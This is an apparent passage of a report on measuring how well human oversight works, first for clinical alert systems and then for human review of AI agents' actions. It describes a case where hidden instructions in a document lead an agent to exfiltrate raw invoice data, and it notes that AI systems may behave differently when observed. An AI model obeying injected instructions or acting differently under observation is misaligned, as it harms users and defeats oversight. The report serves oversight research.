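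The framework distinguishes people who check single outputs as they appear, people who look for patterns across many cases, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. For example, a radiologist might correct one report, while a safety officer notices that the software is getting worse and limits its use. Tests of individual reviewers would miss a failure in the safety officer's work.

Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for documenting who monitors what, when they should step in and what authority they have. They applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The template can reveal design faults, such as the risk in the hiring case that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness as a reduction in harms, but they did not test whether organisations that use the template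 have fewer of them.

Combining a checklist with tests seems most sensible. Auditors can use the checklist to confirm that overseers have the necessary controls, time and written authority, and reserve tests for whether overseers notice errors and act on them, which documents can't establish. Langer and colleagues similarly suggest empirical tests where a checklist gives no clear result. If a monitor's misses could kill people, auditors should run the tests even when the checklist result is clear. If overseers do badly, the auditor should examine their workload and instructions before blaming them, since the EDPS warns that organisations can use overseers as scapegoats for faults in the system.

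The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) calls for standard measures of how well human oversight performs. It also argues that oversight can't make up for a seriously flawed system, and that regulators should ban systems that violate fundamental rights instead of relying on people to correct them.

### Trials first or approval in stages

A regulator could require a randomised trial that measures end outcomes before anyone sells a monitor. The main reason is that a promising monitor can fail to help, as in the INFANT trial, or spread widely before outsiders find that it performs poorly, as Epic's first sepsis model did. A fair test also becomes harder to arrange after adoption, because hospitals come to depend on the alerts.

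The main argument against requiring a trial first is that patients could die during the delay. Escobar and colleagues estimated that Kaiser Permanente's program prevents about three deaths per 1,000 admissions. If that estimate is right, a health service with 100,000 admissions a year that waited two years for a trial would lose about 600 patients whom the program could have saved.

Regulators can reduce both risks by approving a monitor in stages. Suppose this health service is considering a monitor that either prevents three deaths per 1,000 admissions or causes one by distracting staff. All the figures below cover ten years, and all except the three deaths are invented.

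| Policy | If the monitor helps | If it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Use it everywhere at once and never test it | 3,000 deaths prevented | 1,000 deaths caused |
| Wait two years for a trial elsewhere, then decide | 2,400 deaths prevented | None caused |
| Give it to a randomly chosen half of hospitals for two years, then decide | 2,700 deaths prevented | 100 deaths caused |

If help and harm are equally likely, the policies prevent an average of 1,000, 1,200 and 1,300 deaths respectively. On these figures, the randomised rollout is best when the chance that the monitor helps is between 25% and 75%. If the chance is lower, it is better to wait, and if it is higher, the health service should use the monitor everywhere immediately.

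The calculation assumes that two years are enough to get the right answer and that the health service withdraws a harmful monitor when it finds out, but neither is certain. The health service may not withdraw the monitor because staff have come to depend on it, or because the company has little reason to finish a study that could end its sales. A regulator could counter this by making the first approval expire on a fixed date unless the company delivers the promised evidence, so that delay would cost it sales.

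Software changes quickly, which is another argument for approval in stages. The main results of the MASAI and CONCERN trials appeared in journals more than two years after the last participants joined. A company may release several new versions in that time, and few companies could afford a new trial for each.

The FDA lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make to a product and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. However, if the original evidence covered only accuracy, the tests of each update may also cover only accuracy.

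If a trial has shown a benefit, its result may still apply after the system is updated. To check, the operator can run the old and new versions silently on the same patients and compare the flags. If both flag nearly the same people at nearly the same time, and staff see the flags in the same form, the trial's result probably still applies. If the new version flags different patients or doubles the number of flags, it needs new evidence about reviewers and perhaps about outcomes. This comparison can't show the effect of changing who responds to the flags.

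## Human review of AI agents and which clinical methods carry over

Companies now have to decide how people should oversee AI agents, with only a handful of recent studies to guide them. These studies measure what reviewers approve and how they behave, but none shows that review reduces serious harm in real use. To test this, companies will need other methods, some of which they could borrow from medicine.

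### The approval step

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a language model working in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through tools such as email or a command line, observes the result and repeats. Before a risky action, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, the software around the model can pause the loop and ask a person for approval.

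Some systems send every action to a human reviewer. Others use a monitor that lets routine actions through and flags the rest, so the reviewer's job resembles that of Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses. But the reviewer is often the person who gave the agent its task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that this person must supervise the agent while pursuing their own goal.

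A single action may also look harmless when the whole sequence is not. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

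Approving an agent's actions is only one form of oversight. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers also set limits in advance, planned tasks with the agent, watched it work and checked the results afterwards. A study of approval requests therefore measures only part of what people do to keep agents safe.

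### What reviewers approve

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tested three ways of controlling an agent. It analysed data from 113 Americans who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and shopping. The tasks required eleven of these actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

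The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data.

| | Person decides every action | AI model selects actions for review | Person sets rules in advance |
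|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about an overreaching action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules also blocked 14.5 points less than the arrangement with the AI model, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

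The rules did badly mainly because most of them left the decision until the action came up. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then usually said yes. They individually approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Participants had also judged some of the same actions before the simulated day began. They later approved 24 of the 56 actions for which they had answered "never" but set the rule to "ask".

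The middle column is closest to the arrangement in hospitals. The AI model flagged all seven overreaching actions and only three necessary ones, giving it a sensitivity of 100% and a positive predictive value of 70%. Few clinical monitors perform nearly this well. Yet almost half of the overreaching actions still went ahead because participants approved them, which a better monitor could not have prevented.

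Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Between 84% and 100% of participants in each group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The experiment counted this as overreach because nobody had asked for the call, but many people would consider it helpful. Without this action, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, which are still high for actions such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user is travelling.

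The experiment has other weaknesses. Participants spent about 11 minutes on a simulation in which they could not lose money or data. Yan later recruited more people for the rules group alone, so assignment was not fully random, although the result was similar in the original sample. Contrary to predictions, the rules did not reliably save time or match people's earlier preferences better than the AI model did. The third group's approval rate covers only actions that its members had chosen to be asked about, so it is not directly comparable with the other two groups' rates.

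Better information can help reviewers tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, through one of four interfaces. The simplest showed a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but summarised how the earlier steps led to the present request. In the invoice example, this summary showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

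The last column of the table gives d′, calculated from the published totals. As described earlier, d′ measures how well reviewers tell dangerous cases from harmless ones.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 1.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 1.5 |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 1.6 |
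| Summary of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 1.8 |

People became slightly more inclined to refuse any request, but they also became better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. Adding the summary reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 points after adjustment, but this gain is uncertain because the 95% credible interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The researchers had not preregistered the analysis. Even with the best interface, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests when half of all requests were unsafe. Reviewers may miss a larger share of unsafe requests when such requests are rare, as the prevalence effect predicts.

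Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitor without reviewers. The monitor tracks which files an agent has used to create other files and does not use the agent's own account of its work. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If reviewers refused 75.8% of the detected violations, as they did with the summary, the combination would stop about 68% of all violations. When the monitor instead blocked suspicious actions automatically, unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% of cases for one of the agents, with slight disruption to legitimate work. These figures come from different test cases, but they suggest that asking a person to approve an action is a poor choice when the user has already clearly forbidden it. Human approval is more useful where the instructions leave room for judgement.

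### Months of reviewing code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for habituation on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Agents there submit pull requests, which are proposed changes that a person can approve, comment on or send back. The study followed 400 people who wrote 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests over seven months.

Approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

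Approval rates rose for agents' code but not for human programmers' code in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code 30.7% of the time and human code 37.8% of the time. By June, the rate for human code had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents.

This pattern fits habituation, but it would also appear if the agents had improved. All four of the main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues concede that they had no measure of code quality. They favour habituation because people who approved more also commented less, but reviewers would also have less to comment on if the code had improved.

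Their statistical model provides somewhat better evidence. Approvals rose with the number of agent reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the calendar date. If improvements in the software explained the rise, approvals should have followed the date. However, experience and date increase together for any one reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate. People may also learn which tasks to give an agent, which would mean its later submissions really are better.

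Both explanations may be true. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of agents' changes with a serious defect falls from 20% to 10%, while the share of those defects that reviewers catch falls from 80% to 50%. The proportion of all changes that are defective and get past review then rises from 4% to 5%, even though agents produce defective changes half as often. To check for this, a company could ask independent experts to grade a random sample of approved changes from the early and late months, without telling them the dates. It could also plant known defects in both periods.

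### How many actions to send for review

If reviewers tire, a company could make its system less safe by asking them to check more. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation based on 125 actions by coding agents. An AI model scores each action for risk, and the simulated reviewer sees every action above a threshold. Up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity, the reviewer makes no mistakes. After that, reliability drops:

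reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity), but never below 0.2

With a capacity of 25, the simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The catch rate then falls to half by the 50th review and to one in five from the 65th onwards. Sending too few actions for review lets dangerous ones through unseen, but sending too many exhausts the reviewer. The table shows the best balance in the simulation.

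| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The peak results from the assumed fatigue, as Turan acknowledges. If the simulated reviewer never tired, reviewing everything would let no dangerous action through. Nobody measured how fast real people tire at this work, so companies should not adopt 64% or 72% as targets. Turan also deliberately chose difficult cases for the test set, and judged that two-thirds of the actions needed a person's approval or should never run. In ordinary use, where most actions are harmless, the best share to review would probably be much lower.

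Some evidence suggests that too many approval requests drive people to stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, which can spare people hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. The reports describe only sessions that went wrong, so they don't show how much more often accidents happen with automatic approval. They do show that a trial of an approval step should record how many people turn it off.

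### Silent running and randomised flags

Silent running carries over well to AI agents. As in a hospital, people still have to check a sample of unflagged sessions, and the company needs a rule for stepping in when the silent monitor detects something seriously dangerous.

Agents have an advantage here because the company can store a whole session and run later monitors on it. But a stored session shows only what followed from the decisions people made at the time. If a new monitor would have stopped the agent at step five, the recording can't show whether the agent would then have given up, asked for help or tried something else. To find out, the company has to run the agent again in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where the agent's actions have no outside effects.

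Randomised display, in which chance decides whether the reviewer sees a flag, also carries over. Suppose unsafe actions go ahead 40% of the time without a flag and 30% of the time with one. Detecting that difference takes about 350 unsafe actions per group, by the formula used for hospital trials. A large company could collect that many quickly.

Hiding flags about serious dangers would be hard to defend. A company can avoid this by randomly hiding only flags near the threshold, where it doesn't know whether review is worthwhile, or by showing every flag and randomising how much information comes with it. If reviewers are likely to learn from the flags, as hospital staff may from alerts, the company should randomise reviewers or teams rather than individual flags.

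### Seeded cases

Seeded cases suit agents particularly well because a company can copy a real session and change one step. Hossain and colleagues built 36 pairs of tasks this way, each with an attack and a harmless version. If reviewers refuse the attack and approve the harmless version, they have detected the danger and aren't just reacting to an unfamiliar task.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) used planted defects to study 36 people doing programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants readily noticed defects that caused automatic checks to fail. They often missed defects that passed those checks, while feeling highly confident, because they did only general checks or misread the evidence. The interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Hossain and colleagues, 2026) helped people find errors faster but also increased false confidence.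 Reviewers' reported confidence therefore cannot replace tests of how well they find errors.

Small tests give only rough estimates of detection rates. In an audit described in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), the auditor found 10 of 12 planted defects. The 95% interval for the true detection rate runs from 55% to 95%, so the check could be mediocre or excellent.

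Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If the true miss rate is m and the tests are independent, the chance of no misses in n tests is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Seeded cases, all caught | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

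A team that catches all of 300 seeded cases can claim a miss rate below about 1%. With a single miss, the limit rises to about 1.6%. If one flag in 20 is a seeded case, the team has to review 6,000 flags to get through 300 seeded cases, so most companies could make this claim about a team but not about each person in it.

The limit applies only to cases like those tested. If all 300 cases involve an agent deleting files, the result gives no information about agents that leak data. The limit also doesn't cover dangers that the monitor never flags, so a company should seed cases both before and after the monitor and measure the monitor's misses separately from the reviewers'.

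### Workload limits

Hospitals' procedure for setting a threshold by workload also works for agents. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day that could have serious consequences. At 33 seconds each, the median review time with Hossain and colleagues' summary, reviewing all of them would take 92 hours of reviewer time a day. Reviewing the riskiest 5% would take less than five hours.

Systems of similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A company choosing between agents should therefore measure how much review each needs to reach the required reliability.

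A workload limit should also be based on how well people review, not only how long they take. A company could randomly vary the number of flags each reviewer gets per day and include seeded cases at every workload. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70% takes about 290 seeded cases at each of two workloads. Such a trial would replace the assumed fatigue in Turan's simulation with a measurement.

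### Trials that count serious incidents

Trials of end outcomes carry over only in part. Suppose a serious incident, such as an agent wiping a customer's database, occurs once in 100,000 sessions, and a company wants an 80% chance of detecting that human review halves this rate. The formula from the hospital trials gives:

sessions per group = 7.85 × (0.00001 + 0.000005) ÷ (0.000005)² ≈ 4.7 million

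That is hundreds of times as many as the patient trials described earlier needed, yet only about 47 incidents would occur without review and 24 with it. A platform with a million sessions a day could finish the trial in ten days, but a company with 10,000 a day would need more than two and a half years and would probably replace the agent several times in that period. Randomising whole customers instead of sessions, so that no user is in both groups, would require even more sessions.

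Even on a large platform, the trial works only if someone recognises the incidents. A hospital knows which patients have died, but an agent may send a confidential file to the wrong person without anyone noticing. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that agents rarely signal uncertainty and that users usually discover errors only by inspecting the work. If the company recognises one incident in ten, it will need about 47 million sessions per group.

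Unequal recognition of incidents between the groups is a worse problem, because a larger trial doesn't fix it. Suppose review halves the number of incidents, from 47 to about 24. The company learns of 20% of incidents without review and 40% with it, because reviewers open more sessions and report what they find. It will count about nine incidents in each group and conclude that review made no difference.

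Random audits won't solve this, because checking 10,000 sessions would have only about a 10% chance of finding any incidents. It is better to look for signs that don't depend on the approval system, such as restored backups, reversed payments and customer complaints, and to search for them in the same way in both groups. The people who judge whether something was an incident shouldn't know which group it came from.

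A trial could also count less serious but more common failures. If an incident occurs once in 1,000 sessions, detecting a halving of that rate takes about 47,000 sessions per group. Counting common failures has the same weakness as measuring process outcomes in medicine, since review might prevent many deleted files without preventing the rare disaster people fear most. The company would have to show that both kinds of failure arise in the same way and that reviewers can stop both equally well.

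A staggered rollout may be possible where full randomisation isn't. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who run trials of how AI affects people's performance. One noted that companies often introduce a product in phases anyway, so researchers could get a comparison at little extra cost. As with staggered rollouts in hospitals, the order must not favour customers who are already more careful.

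### How agents differ from patients

Clinicians often disagree about a diagnosis, but medicine usually has some event to count, such as a death or a cardiac arrest. An AI agent's work may have no agreed right answer. In Yan's experiment, the airport call was overreach according to the written instructions, but most participants considered it good service. Turan asked a language model to label actions while playing a cautious, a pragmatic or a strict reviewer, and the three sets of labels agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Human reviewers might agree more or less than that.

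A company can reduce the problem by writing down what the agent may do, before the task starts, and judging each action against that text. It should report unclear cases separately, because forcing them into "safe" or "dangerous" would make the accuracy figures depend on who labelled them.

Software also changes much faster than treatments do. One researcher in Paskov and colleagues' study noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests although its name was the same, and the earlier version was no longer available. If both groups in a trial receive such an update at the same time, the comparison between them stays fair, but the result applies to a mixture of versions. The researchers propose that developers keep a fixed version available until a study ends. For a long trial, this could mean testing an agent that nobody uses any more. As with medical monitors, a company can instead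 run new trials only for updates that change the flags substantially, but with AI agents it also has to watch for changes in the agent's behaviour.

A hospital monitor is unlike the patient it watches, but an AI agent and its monitor may both be language models trained on similar text, so they may misinterpret an instruction in the same way. Suppose an agent makes 100 serious errors, and the monitor catches 90% of those that don't come from a shared misinterpretation. If none of the errors come from one, the monitor misses 10. If 20 do, it misses all 20 and 8 of the other 80, for a total of 28.

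A monitor could still score 90% on a test with planted errors, so the company also needs to test it on the agent's own errors that people or other checks found. A monitor that works differently from the agent should share fewer of its faults. Hossain and colleagues' monitor, for example, relies on a record of what the agent did with each file.

An AI system may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing or observing it, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

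### Replaying sessions

Optimists reply that agents are far easier to experiment on than patients. A company can save a session just before a risky action and rerun it from there a hundred times with different monitors, prompts and thresholds, which is impossible with a deteriorating patient. It can also assign sessions to groups automatically, at almost no cost, and collect more sessions in a week than most hospitals admit patients in a year.

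A company can use replays to test the software. It can compare monitors on the same sessions, find which instructions confuse an agent and estimate how many flags a new threshold would produce. With enough computing power, it could repeat these tests for every new version, which would remove much of the difficulty that rapid updates cause.

Repeated testing is harder with human reviewers because a reviewer who has seen a session can't judge it afresh. Every new test therefore needs new cases or new reviewers. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues raised this problem about requests to repeat a study with a newer model, which would mean recruiting another group of participants. Researchers also can't replay six months of reviewing to see whether attention fades. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents also erodes the skills reviewers need to catch mistakes, and a trial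 lasting days would not detect this.

Replays can't reproduce most harm either. A sandbox can show that an agent would have sent a confidential file, but not whether the recipient would have read it, deleted it or passed it on. Because experiments are easy to run, a large company has no excuse for lacking good evidence on its monitor's accuracy and its reviewers' catch rates. Evidence on prevented harm will still take longer and cost more.

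The table sets out what a company can borrow from clinical research and what it would have to change.

| Method | What carries over | What must be added |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Measuring flags and accuracy on live data before anyone acts on them | Written limits on what the agent may do, checks of unflagged sessions, and reruns in a sandbox to see what the agent does after a refusal |
| Randomised display of flags | Comparing equally risky actions with and without a flag | An exception for serious dangers, and randomisation by reviewer or team where people learn from flags |
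| Seeded cases | Measuring catch rates during ordinary work | Harmless twins of each dangerous case, errors that agents made by themselves, and new cases as agents change |
| Workload limits | Setting the threshold by what reviewers can handle | Measured catch rates at different workloads, and a count of people who switch approval off |
| Staggered rollout | Using customers who are still waiting as a control group | A random order, and a record of every change of version |
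| Trials of end outcomes | Random assignment and the usual sample-size formula | Millions of sessions for rare incidents, and equally thorough detection of incidents in both groups |
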